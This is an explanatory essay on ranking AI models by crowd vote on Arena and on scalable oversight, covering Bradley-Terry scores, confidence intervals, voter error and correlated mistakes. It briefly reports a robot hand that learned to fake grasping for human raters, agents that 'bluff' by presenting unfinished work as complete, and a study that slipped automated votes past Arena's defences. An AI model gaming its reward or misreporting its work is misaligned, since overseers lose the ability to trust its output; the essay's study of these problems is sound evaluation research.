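# Ranking AI models by popular vote when the models know more than the voters

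## How does a crowd leaderboard work, and what is scalable oversight?

A crowd leaderboard ranks AI models by the votes of many users. Each user asks a question of their own, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the one they prefer. A statistical procedure then turns the votes into a score for each model. The largest such site is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Its ranking of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gets most of the attention, but Arena also ranks models that make images and video.

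Anyone can vote on Arena, and the site does not test what voters know. This matters little while the models make mistakes that an ordinary reader can spot, but once the models know more than the voters, a voter may be unable to tell which of two answers is right. Research on scalable oversight studies the general problem of how a judge can reliably evaluate a system more capable than the judge.

### One battle, step by step

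Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Suppose a user who takes tablets for high blood pressure has a sore back and wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe. The user types in the question, and the site picks two models and shows both answers without names (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). The user can vote at once or ask follow-up questions, which go to the same two models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site founders' paper on their method, describes four voting options: the first answer, the second answer, "tie" and "both are bad". After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and draws a new pair for the next prompt.

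Voters see the models' names only after voting, so that nobody can favour a brand. Users can also choose two named models to compare, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes do not count towards the ranking. A user could still ask a model who made it, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker. They also developed a test for suspicious voters that compares the votes from one internet address with earlier votes on the same pairs of models.

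The founders asked voters to choose between two answers rather than score each out of ten, because they saw no way to get so many strangers to apply the same scoring standard. They let users write all the prompts, to get a wide variety of real questions. In the data collected by January 2024, the average prompt was 95 tokens long (a token is a word or a fragment of one), the average answer was 269 tokens, and the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns. A typical battle was one short question and two answers of perhaps two hundred words each.

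Arena does not pay its voters. In a June 2025 introduction to the site, it told them they need not vote if they were unsure, and argued that unpaid votes are good because they come from real interest. Arena counts among its voters subject experts who bring questions from their own work, but its *FAQ* describes the best evaluations as reflecting the experience of all kinds of people, "not just expert opinion".

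One strength of the design is that the voter also asked the question, and so knows better than anyone what it was for. But people often ask a question because they do not know the answer. The user with the sore back can tell which reply is clearer and which one took the blood-pressure tablets into account. If the two replies disagree about the drug, the user would have to look it up or ask a pharmacist to find out which is right, and the site requires neither before a vote.

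### From votes to scores

A plain winning percentage would make a poor ranking, since a model could look strong by meeting weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor one score, so that the difference between two scores sets the chance that one beats the other. If models A and B have scores sA and sB, then

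P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((sB - sA)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is -100/400, or -0.25, and ten to that power is about 0.562. Dividing 1 by 1.562 gives 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the decisive votes, meaning those in which the voter picks a winner. The same formula gives these results for other leads.

| Lead in points | Expected share of decisive votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
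| 10 | 51% |
| 25 | 54% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The scale comes from chess, where the Elo rating system uses the same curve. Arena multiplies its fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings, a step it describes as cosmetic. (The factor of 400 applies when the formula uses powers of ten. Chiang and colleagues use powers of *e*, for which the matching factor is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174.) Adding the same number to every score would not change any prediction, so an Arena score of 1,500 has meaning only in comparison with another model's score.

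With two models, one can reverse the formula to get the score gap from the votes. If A wins 640 of 1,000 decisive votes, its odds are 640 to 360, or 1.78 to 1, and 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 1.78 gives a lead of 100 points. With hundreds of models, this direct calculation no longer works, so a computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. These scores allow comparisons between models that voters have never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A's odds against C are 1.78 times 1.78, or 3.16 to 1, so the formula predicts that A would beat C in 76% of decisive votes.

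That prediction depends on the assumption that a single number captures how a model fares against every opponent. Voters could in principle prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores would fit those preferences. The score also averages over whatever users ask, so a model that excels at poetry and fails at chemistry can have the same score as one that does the reverse.

Chiang and colleagues concentrated Arena's battles on pairs of models whose results were still uncertain, which saves votes. They then weighted each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing its pair, because otherwise the scores would lean towards the pairs shown most often. Arena has since extended the formula with "style control", which adjusts for features of the answers such as length and formatting.

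### Confidence intervals and tied ranks

Another thousand users would have voted a little differently, so every score carries some sampling error. In the two-model example, 640 wins in 1,000 votes give a 95% confidence interval of about 78 to 123 points for the true lead. With 6,400 wins in 10,000 votes, the interval shrinks to between 93 and 107. Halving an interval takes roughly four times the votes. Chiang and colleagues used a simulation to compare two ways of computing Arena's intervals, and chose sandwich standard errors because they gave narrower intervals in large samples. With enough votes, this method also remains valid where the Bradley-Terry formula fits the votes imperfectly.

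In one snapshot of Arena, the first-placed model scored 1,526, plus or minus 10, on 4,273 votes, and the sixth-placed model scored 1,503, plus or minus 3, on 84,375 votes. A lead of 23 points means winning about 53% of decisive votes. Newer models tend to have wider intervals, so Arena shows them more often than others.

When models' intervals overlap, the votes do not settle their order. In the original method, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so several models could share first place. Since November 2025, Arena has given each model its own rank, based on score alone, and shown next to it a "rank spread" from the best to the worst place the intervals allow. The best place follows the old rule. The worst place is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of this model's interval.

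The top model in the snapshot has an interval of 1,516 to 1,536. No other model's interval lies wholly above it, so its best rank is 1. The second and third models' intervals end at 1,527 and 1,517, both above 1,516, so its worst rank is 3. This gives it a rank spread of 1 to 3. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. By this generous definition, the fourth model, with a spread of 3 to 10, is tied with the leader because both could be third, even though its interval ends at 1,513, below the bottom of the leader's.

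These calculations account for chance in which users voted, which prompts they entered, and which models they were assigned, but they don't measure whether the voters were right. If most voters prefer a mistaken answer, more votes will narrow the interval around that preference without correcting the mistake.

### What Arena has become

Chatbot Arena opened in April 2023 as one of several projects of LMSYS, a research collective that began at Berkeley. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. The leaderboard later moved to its own website (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and took the name LMArena. The founders turned it into a company in April 2025. In January 2026, when it had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries, it shortened its name to Arena.

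Arena has grown quickly since then. In June 2026 its co-founder and chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors in *$100M in eight months*. These totals cover many kinds of task, with separate leaderboards for text, web development, search, images, video and more. The Text leaderboard, which people usually mean by "the" Arena ranking, was based on 9.2 million votes for 427 models when Arena (2026) updated it on 22 November.

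According to Forbes Greece's *Arena* (2026), Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Its valuation in January was $1.7 billion. Its income comes from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put the service's annualized sales at $30 million by December 2025 and $100 million by the following June. Both figures project sales at the time over a full year, but customers pay by use, so those sales may not recur.

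The developers are the most important audience for the rankings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena positions when they launch a model, and The Next Web calls the leaderboard the de facto scorecard for the most advanced systems. Developers can also enter unreleased models in Arena's battles under codenames, and can test several variants to see which one voters like best before deciding what to release. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for instance, first appeared there as "Nano-Banana". By April 2025, Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests. It publishes a score only if the model becomes publicly available.

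In *How It Works*, Arena tells users that it shares some of their feedback with model developers "to help them build better models". A vote can thus affect the next model as well as the standing of the current ones. Other businesses use the results to find out which model would serve them best, and Arena cites them as one reason for its growth. Academic researchers use the samples of conversations and votes that Arena publishes.

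Arena therefore earns money from some of the companies it ranks. Angelopoulos told the Latent Space podcast that no developer can pay to get onto the public leaderboard or off it. Outsiders can check only part of this. The code that computes the rankings is public, but Arena publishes only some of the votes, so they can't recompute the full table.

By its October funding round, the company itself was arguing that AI had advanced faster than the market's ability to evaluate it. Forbes Greece reports that Arena has begun to rate agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. Evaluating an agent requires checking both the finished work and whether the agent followed its instructions, kept within its limits and gave a true account of what it did.

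### What scalable oversight means

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a less capable judge reliably evaluate a more capable system. The judge could not have produced the system's answer and may be unable to check it, but still has to reward it or rank it against another.

A judge who cannot produce an answer may still be able to check one. Someone who cannot solve a hard sudoku can confirm in a minute that a completed grid obeys the rules. The problem arises when the judge cannot check the answer either, or when checking takes more time or effort than the judge can give. A customer can run a new program on a few examples and see that it works without noticing a security hole. A client can enjoy reading a legal memo without knowing that it omits the one decision that would defeat the case. The judge wants to reward quality but sees only the text. Quality here means how good an answer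 is, including whether it is correct, by the standard that a competent expert with enough time would apply.

People have long lived with this problem. Hardly any patient can assess a surgeon's technique, so patients rely on medical boards, second opinions and the courts. But all of these depend at some point on other surgeons, who know as much as the one under review. If an AI system surpasses the best human experts in a subject, no person can fill that role. Oversight is "scalable" if it keeps working as the gap between judge and system widens. The term originally had a narrower meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, was mainly concerned with the expense of human feedback, since a person cannot comment on everything a machine does in training.

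The question became practical because of how developers train language models. A programmer can write a rule that defines a win at chess, and a system can learn by practising against it, but nobody can write such a rule for a helpful answer. Developers therefore turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers from a model and pick the better one, thousands of times over. The developers then train a second system, the reward model, to predict those choices. They commonly use the same Bradley-Terry formula as Arena, but to score individual answers rather than models. Finally, they adjust the language model step by step so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

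This procedure uses human choice as a stand-in for quality, so training pushes the model towards good answers when the person can tell them from bad ones, and otherwise towards whatever wins approval. A simple case arose in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people compare video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it had taken hold. The people watching understood what grasping is, but they couldn't tell from a single camera angle that the hand wasn't doing it.

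A second camera would have exposed the hand, but checking a long legal argument or a medical recommendation takes expert knowledge, which is much more expensive. Developers do hire lawyers and doctors to compare answers, although this works only while the experts know more than the model. Adding more people with the same expertise does not help if they all miss the same mistake. The people who compare answers for a developer are usually paid and follow written guidelines, whereas Arena voters are unpaid visitors with questions of their own and no guidelines.

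## Is ranking models by popular vote really an oversight problem?

A crowd leaderboard and an oversight procedure have much the same parts.

| Scalable oversight | Crowd leaderboard |
|---|---|
| A judge who knows less than the system | A voter, often with no training in the subject |
| The system under review | The two models in a battle |
| The judge's verdict | The vote |
| The reward that shapes the next version | The ranking, and the votes that developers train on |

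The last row applies because developers adjust their models and pay attention to the votes, even though a leaderboard does not itself adjust any model. Arena told its voters in 2025 that their preferences had already changed how companies train models and which ones they release. In April of that year, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to suit human preference, according to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. In October 2026 Arena itself trained image models using 5 million votes directly as a reward, along with scores against written criteria, and lifted one of them to second place on its text-to-image leaderboard.

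The row about the judge is the doubtful one. A voter is a weak judge only if choosing well requires knowledge that the voter lacks and can't easily get, and many requests don't require such knowledge.

### Taste, checkable results and answers beyond the voter

Suppose someone asks two models for a joke for a colleague who is retiring from the tax office. One offers a pun about deductions, the other describes a farewell cake that comes with a receipt, and the user votes for the cake because it made them laugh. No expert could overrule that vote, because the joke only had to amuse the person who asked. Arena's founders had such requests in mind when they chose voting over a fixed test. In Latent Space's 2024 interview *In the Arena*, they pointed out that an email or a story has no correct version to score against. In the documentation for its own arena software, NVIDIA similarly recommends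 human votes for subjective questions and an automatic measure wherever a correct answer exists.

Another user asks for a web page that splits a restaurant bill. She opens both pages and enters a bill of 90 for three people. One page shows 30, and the button on the other does nothing. She could not have written either page, but her vote on what they visibly do is as good as a programmer's.

Suppose a tenant asks whether it is too late to sue a landlord who kept her deposit four years ago. One answer explains, in friendly and orderly paragraphs, that she has six years. The other says that the deadline passed after three. To judge which is right, she would need to know which law covers her lease and how courts apply it. A student who asks for a long proof has the same problem if he can read every line but cannot tell whether each follows from the one before. Votes like these raise an oversight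 problem because the model with the wrong answer can win, and the voter cannot tell from the exchange that it was wrong.

A request that is too hard for one voter to judge can be easy for another. A housing lawyer, for example, might put the tenant's question to Arena as a test. In *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, a Hacker News thread opened by jumploops, one commenter reported asking only about niche subjects they knew perfectly well, in order to catch mistakes. Another replied that such users are probably not typical. Without testing what voters know, Arena cannot tell how many battles are too hard for the people judging them.

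A single answer can also mix taste with fact. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and selected mathematical questions with a definite answer. Two AI models graded the replies, and the researchers kept the 2,143 battles on which the graders agreed. In 23% of these, one reply was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. Voters made mistakes on complex formulas and on precise calculations such as taxes and discount rates. In 67% of the battles both replies were right, but voters picked a winner in 56% of those. Something other than correctness therefore decided about 800 votes, while correctness could have separated the two models in about 490. Even in mathematics, much of a model's score reflects how it explains its answers.

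Political disputes fit none of these categories well. A voter's opinion may decide the vote without showing which answer is better. Jung and colleagues found 81 decisive battles in which one model took a side and the other set out several viewpoints. The model that took a side won 54% of them, too close to half to show that voters preferred either approach.

### How voting differs from oversight in a laboratory

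In a laboratory, researchers usually choose what the judge examines and can target suspected weaknesses. Arena's voters ask their own questions, so a serious flaw that nobody asks about will not affect the ranking. But each voter knows why they asked their question, which outsiders may find hard to work out. *BrowserArena* (2025) applied Arena's method to AI agents that carry out tasks on real websites. It recruited new judges to compare the same pairs of attempts, and their majority choice matched that of the person who had set the task in 63.2% of cases. Missing context is only one possible reason for the mismatches, because the new judges took 57 seconds on average and did not agree much with one another either.

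Voters also compare answers, whereas an overseer may have to decide whether a single answer is safe to act on, which a comparison cannot settle. If both answers to the tenant are wrong, one will still win unless she picks "both are bad", and she has no reason to.

Arena also has millions of visitors, while a laboratory might employ a few dozen specialists, and individual mistakes can cancel out in a large crowd. Another commenter in the thread that jumploops opened argued that voters need no expertise as long as they are right more than half the time. The argument works only if their mistakes are unrelated.

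Finally, Arena has no answer key to check votes against. In sandwiching experiments, non-experts try to get expert-level results from a model that knows more than they do, and experts check the outcome. Arena has had a partial substitute since July 2026, when it added an optional ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. AI search agents check the claims that a web search can settle, such as a legal deadline, but a search might not settle how a court would treat a particular lease. The result of these checks makes up 25% of the weighting, and about a quarter of text battles contain no claim that can be checked this way. In explaining the change, Arena, which runs the largest crowd leaderboard, accepted that its voters can't do part of the job. It said that people increasingly trust models on questions outside their own knowledge, and that models are increasingly better than people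 at checking facts.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Voters may not need to know as much as the models, because some answers, like a completed sudoku, are easy to check. The bill-splitting page is one example, and two votes that critics cite as failures also involved answers that were easy to check. Surge AI, which has a commercial interest because it sells expert evaluation, describes a vote in which the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so anyone who remembers the formula for the area of a circle could have caught the error. In Surge's other example, the winning answer misplaced a line that Dorothy speaks in *The Wizard of Oz*. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that voters could have checked this by watching the first thirty minutes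 of the film.

Other answers are harder to check. Nothing on the page reveals an omission, like the missing decision in a legal memo. Checking a proof takes less skill than finding it, but may still take a degree in the subject, because a reader who cannot follow a step cannot tell whether the proof has a gap or skips something specialists consider too obvious to spell out. Some advice can only be judged later. Surge AI has started a rival leaderboard, Antidote, whose expert graders consider which answer a user would still be glad of a month later, but even experts have to predict that when they grade.

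Effort also matters. Watching half an hour of *The Wizard of Oz* is not difficult, but few people would do it for an unpaid vote.

### Voters who cannot judge and voters who do not look

The tenant and the cake-pan voter both chose without knowing which answer was right, but for different reasons. Two commenters in the Hacker News thread disagreed about why voters fall short. One thought the average person "no longer smart enough" to help improve AI models, and the other answered that the average unpaid person doesn't care to read closely enough. Surge AI, which disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed, mostly blames inattention. Both of its examples are errors that a little effort would have prevented, but it offers no measurement to support its claim that voters skim for two seconds.

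Carelessness and lack of ability need different remedies. A site can reduce carelessness by paying voters, asking for reasons or dropping people who fail attention checks. None of this would help the tenant, who couldn't tell which answer was better however long she studied them. She needs a lawyer, a reliable source or some other aid. To find out which problem is larger, one could give voters the same pairs again with plenty of time and a reward for accuracy. The remaining mistakes would mostly be due to lack of ability.

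Arena has recently begun to count votes from people who did not come to the site to judge models. Its founders acknowledged in 2024 that many visitors came for free access to the models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site started turning 10% of ordinary chats into battles in March 2026, and votes from these battles have counted towards the rankings since May. These battles tend to involve longer and harder prompts. The votes also showed a bias towards the answer on the left, which Arena now corrects for statistically. One would expect such a bias if some users were clicking just to get on with their conversation.

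*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) divides poor votes into apathetic, adversarial and arbitrary ones. Apathetic voters have no incentive to choose well and may click at random. Adversarial voters want to push a particular model up the rankings. Arbitrary votes come from sincere people whose question has no settled answer, so another sincere person could easily choose the other way.

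To measure the effect of apathy, Zhao and colleagues treated 55,000 published Arena votes as the truth and replaced some of them with random choices. With 10% of the votes random, two of the three test models moved five places, though all three were rare in the data, which made them easier to shift. For the adversarial case, the researchers wrote a program that recognised a chosen model's answers more than 90% of the time. When such a program controlled 10% of the votes, each test model rose at least four places. They also showed that an attack was practical by getting 100 automated queries past Arena's defences in October 2024, voting "tie" each time to avoid distorting the ranking. To study arbitrary votes, they had four committed computer science students rate answers to questions such as how to improve the education system, with no time limit. The students agreed little more than they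 would have by chance.

Apathetic and arbitrary votes are hard to tell apart. In the 2025 votes that Jung and colleagues analysed, more than 1,000 prompts were only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset. Some voters may have preferred the warmer reply, and others may have chosen without caring which was better. Zhao and colleagues suggested asking for written reasons to discourage apathetic votes, but they did not want to discard arbitrary votes, which can show that two models are about equally good.

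The tenant fits none of the three classes. She reads carefully, does not care which model wins, and has asked a question with a right answer. Her vote is an honest mistake, and research on scalable oversight is about mistakes of this kind. A site can look for careless or dishonest voters by checking who disagrees with everyone else, but that check would not expose the tenant's error if most other tenants would make it too.

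### What does a vote mean?

Whether the voter has made a mistake depends on what the vote is for. Arena asks voters "which answer best fits your needs", and its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) states that the standard leaderboard ranks on preference alone. In slides from 2024, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Angelopoulos told Latent Space the same year that the site represents the people who vote and tries not to judge their biases. If preference is all that a leaderboard should measure, a sincere vote cannot be wrong, and ranking models by vote is not an oversight problem.

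This position has considerable merit. People use AI for many things that have no correct answer, and a ranking based on facts alone could reward a useless model. As Arena points out, a model can avoid every false statement by making no claims. Arena's preference and factuality scores are only weakly correlated, so dropping the votes would lose much of what users care about.

But preferences often rest on beliefs. The tenant prefers the six-year answer because she thinks it is true, and she would withdraw her vote if a lawyer corrected her. She needed to find out whether she could still sue. Anyone who wants a leaderboard to measure preference therefore has to decide whether to measure what voters prefer when they vote, as Arena does, or what they would prefer if they knew the facts.

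Many readers take the ranking as a measure of capability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) called Arena the "go-to leaderboard for ranking the most capable AI systems". Arena encourages this reading. In 2026 it described its leaderboards as covering "frontier AI capabilities", and said that Max, a service that uses votes to choose a model for each prompt, picks the most capable one. Zhao and colleagues noted that the developers of several automatic tests, including AlpacaEval and WildBench, also cited a high correlation with Arena as evidence that their tests worked.

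All eight computer science researchers interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) distrusted leaderboards, but all of them still used leaderboards to roughly narrow down which models to try. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) conclude that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users. They rely mainly on Singh and colleagues' findings about private testing and unequal access to data. Those findings concern the advantages of large developers and do not show what persuades voters.

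Ranking models by preference gives the same order as ranking them by capability, as long as people prefer the better answers. This is true almost by definition for jokes and nearly true for simple web pages. The more often people ask for things they cannot check, the less reliably popularity indicates capability.

Arena has already stopped relying on pairwise votes to rank agents. When Arena (2026) launched its agent leaderboard in June, it combined five signals from each session. Two came from the agent's technical errors, but the other three still depended on whether the user marked the task a success, praised or complained, and accepted corrections. Arena also reported that agents occasionally present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent may well mark the task a success.

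## What happens to the scores when voters can no longer tell which answer is better?

As voters lose the ability to tell which of two models' answers is better, more of their votes become guesses and the models' scores move closer together. The better model keeps a shrinking lead if the guesses split evenly. But if they lean slightly towards the worse model, that model can end up ahead, and a large number of votes then makes the wrong order look certain.

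### When the guesses split evenly

Suppose competent experts with enough time would prefer model A's answer to model B's in 75% of battles. By Arena's formula, that is a lead of 191 points. Let f be the share of prompts on which voters can tell which answer is better. A wins 75% of those. On the rest voters guess, and A wins half:

A's win rate = 0.75 × f + 0.5 × (1 - f)

If f is 0.4, then in every 100 battles A wins 30 of the 40 that voters can judge and 30 of the other 60, for a win rate of 60% and a lead of 70 points. If f falls to 0.1, A wins 7.5 of the 10 that voters can judge and 45 of the other 90, for a win rate of 52.5% and a lead of 17 points. Most of the lead disappears even though neither the models nor their order has changed.

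A smaller gap takes more votes to detect. About 100 votes are enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from an even split with 95% confidence, while a 52.5% win rate takes about 1,500. Halving f quadruples the number of votes needed. A site as large as Arena can often collect that many, so guesses that split evenly between the two answers reduce the precision of its scores more than their accuracy.

Unsure voters can also choose "tie". *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) counts each tie as half a win for each model, which on average has the same effect as the voter picking at random. Dropping the ties instead would give the informed votes more weight. If f is 0.1 and half of the unsure voters choose "tie", A wins 54.5% of the remaining votes and leads by 32 points rather than 17. Dropping ties helps only if unsure voters choose "tie", and Arena's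 voters picked a winner in most battles that consisted only of a greeting.

The value of f also differs between pairs of models. Weak models make many mistakes that anyone can spot. Two strong models both handle the easy prompts well and differ mainly on the hard ones, so f is probably lowest, and the compression greatest, at the top of the table.

### When the guesses lean

Now suppose that B sounds a little more confident, and that A therefore wins only 47% of the battles voters cannot judge.

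| Prompts voters can judge | A's win rate, even guesses | A's lead in points | A's win rate, leaning guesses | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 191 | 75% | 191 |
| 40% | 60% | 70 | 58.2% | 57 |
| 10% | 52.5% | 17 | 49.8% | -1 |
| 5% | 51.3% | 9 | 48.4% | -11 |

A wins 75% of the vote on prompts voters can judge and 47% on the others, so it falls behind once voters can judge fewer than about 11% of prompts. That threshold would rise to 17% if A won 45% of the guesses, and to 29% if it won 40%.

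With 10,000 votes on this pair, the margin of error is about one percentage point. A result of 49.8% is too close to call, but a result of 48.4% has an interval from 47.4% to 49.4%, all of it below half. The site would then report with confidence that B leads by between 4 and 18 rating points. With only 1,000 votes, the margin would be about three percentage points, and the site would treat the order as unsettled.

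These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that voters' bias favours the same model across many prompts. A preference for confident answers doesn't change the ranking if A and B sound equally confident, or if each sounds more confident about half the time. Arena's voters also weren't close to the tipping point in mathematics, the one subject where this is easy to check. Jung and colleagues found that when only one answer was right, voters chose it 74% of the time. If voters guessed evenly whenever they couldn't tell which answer was right, they could tell in 48% of those battles.

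### Why more votes do not correct a shared mistake

The Hacker News commenter who argued that voters need no expertise, as long as they are right more than half the time, relied on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a group chooses between a right and a wrong option by majority vote, that each member has the same chance of being right, and that their errors are independent.

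If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Larger groups do better. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. But the theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time. At 45%, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost never.

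A leaderboard uses majority vote to decide which model is better. If model A is better, the chance that a vote is correct is A's win rate. More votes make the correct ranking more certain if that rate is 52.5%, but they make the wrong ranking more certain if it is 48.4%.

Pollsters call a similar effect the Big Data Paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021 with the official records. The larger survey typically had 25,000 respondents, who were not a random sample, and its error averaged 37%, compared with 14% for a designed survey of about 2,700 people. If both had been simple random samples, the margin of error would have been at most about 0.6 percentage points for the larger survey and 1.9 for the smaller, so the larger one would have looked more trustworthy.

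Condorcet's other assumption, independence, fails more easily than it seems. Secret voting stops voters from copying one another, but according to *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common causes such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking can still make their votes correlated. If many tenants have read the same outdated web page about legal deadlines, they will make the same mistake even if they have never met. Shared mistakes push votes in the same direction, so they don't cancel out as random errors do.

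Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) revised the theorem to allow for this. They assumed that votes are independent only once the common causes are fixed, and that these causes help voters more often than they mislead them. More precisely, a voter's chance of being right must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. They concluded that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". Suppose voters are right 60% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 40% of the time on the misleading fifth. A single voter is then right on 56% of all questions, and a majority of 101 voters on about 79%. No crowd can do better than 80%, because larger crowds are more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions.

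How much shared error costs can be measured if the right answers are known. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of statements, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then computed how strongly the judges' errors coincided, as an average correlation φ between pairs of judges, and used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes k judges are worth:

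effective votes = k / (1 + (k - 1) × φ)

Nine judges with a correlation (φ) of 0.39 amount to about 2.2 effective votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges of the same ability. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independence would predict fewer than one. Weighting the judges by their accuracy hardly helped, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors coincide more. Under the formula, adding more judges can never raise the number of effective votes above 1/φ, which here is about 2.6.

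Human annotators did better in the same comparison. Kohli estimated that ten of them were worth four to six independent votes, depending on the dataset. But the answer key was itself the majority choice of 100 human annotators, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as the right answer. The estimate therefore cannot rule out the kind of error that would reverse a leaderboard. Arena's votes are spread over many prompts, so a common misconception about one law affects only a few votes, but habits of judgment that apply to nearly every prompt could distort the ranking.

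### A reversal in machine translation

Translation researchers ran into this problem before today's chatbots existed. They had long relied on crowd workers to rate translation systems, but *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warned that the studies supporting this practice had used older systems, so their findings might not hold for better ones.

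In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) compared crowd workers' and professional translators' rankings of entries to a 2020 translation competition. For Chinese to English, the competition's crowd workers had ranked one human translation last of nine. Professional translators who marked every error they found ranked it second of ten, behind another human translation.

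The competition's crowd workers had compared each entry with a reference translation rather than the Chinese original, which may explain part of the reversal. But Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professionals rate translations on the same 0-to-6 scale while seeing the original text. The crowd ranked the same human translation seventh of ten, while the professionals ranked it second. The crowd's favourite was a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh.

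For English-to-German translation, the crowd's scores were closer to a compressed version of the professionals' scores. The crowd's average scores for the ten entries ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, a spread four times as wide. Both groups ranked the same two human translations highest and the same machine system last, but the crowd ranked a third human translation fifth instead of third. The crowd gave one rating per passage and the professionals gave three, so chance could explain some of the differences in order among entries with nearly equal scores.

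According to *REBEAL* (2026), human reference translations are no longer the best, so the professionals' preference for them in 2021 is weak evidence about today's systems. The finding about the raters is a separate one. Using the same texts and the same scale, people without professional training saw smaller differences than the professionals did and sometimes arrived at a different order.

### What one score hides when voters differ

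In the calculation above, f was the share of prompts that voters can judge. It could equally be the share of votes from people able to judge. If 10% of votes come from specialists who favour A three to one, and the other 90% lean towards B by 53 to 47, A again wins 49.8%. The leaderboard then shows the models as nearly equal, although specialists clearly favour A. Nobody could recover that preference from the total without knowing which votes came from specialists.

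Voters can also differ because they want different things. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, describes two hypothetical electorates choosing among six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from a down to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, opinions are scattered, but every user's favourite is a, b or c. In both electorates, the alphabetically earlier model in any pair wins 60% of the votes, so a Bradley-Terry ranking runs from a down to f in both cases. If users try only the top three models, everyone in the scattered electorate will find their favourite, but 40% of users in the divided one will find only the three models they like least.

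The votes contain a hint that one score per model is too few. If a beats b and b beats c with 60% each, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a beats c with 69%, but here a also wins only 60% against c. The mismatch shows that the formula fits badly, but not which electorate produced it. Haghtalab and colleagues propose choosing the top k models so that no more than about 1/k of users prefer any one excluded model to all of them. In the divided electorate, a, b and c fail that test as a top three, because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of them. The method needs several comparisons from each user, chosen based on earlier answers, which is more than most Arena voters provide in one visit.

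Real votes do vary between groups. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings to Arena votes in different languages and found that Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, ranked last of 52 in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. They conclude that the global ranking is largely misleading. Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they judged each group's ranking on the same votes they used to fit it and accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, where chance alone can spread the scores widely. They also point out that 72% of decisive votes are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair. But the same share cancels in an ordinary contest where model A leads model B by 100 points. A wins about 64 of every 100 votes, and B's 36 votes cancel 36 of A's, which makes 72 cancelled votes.

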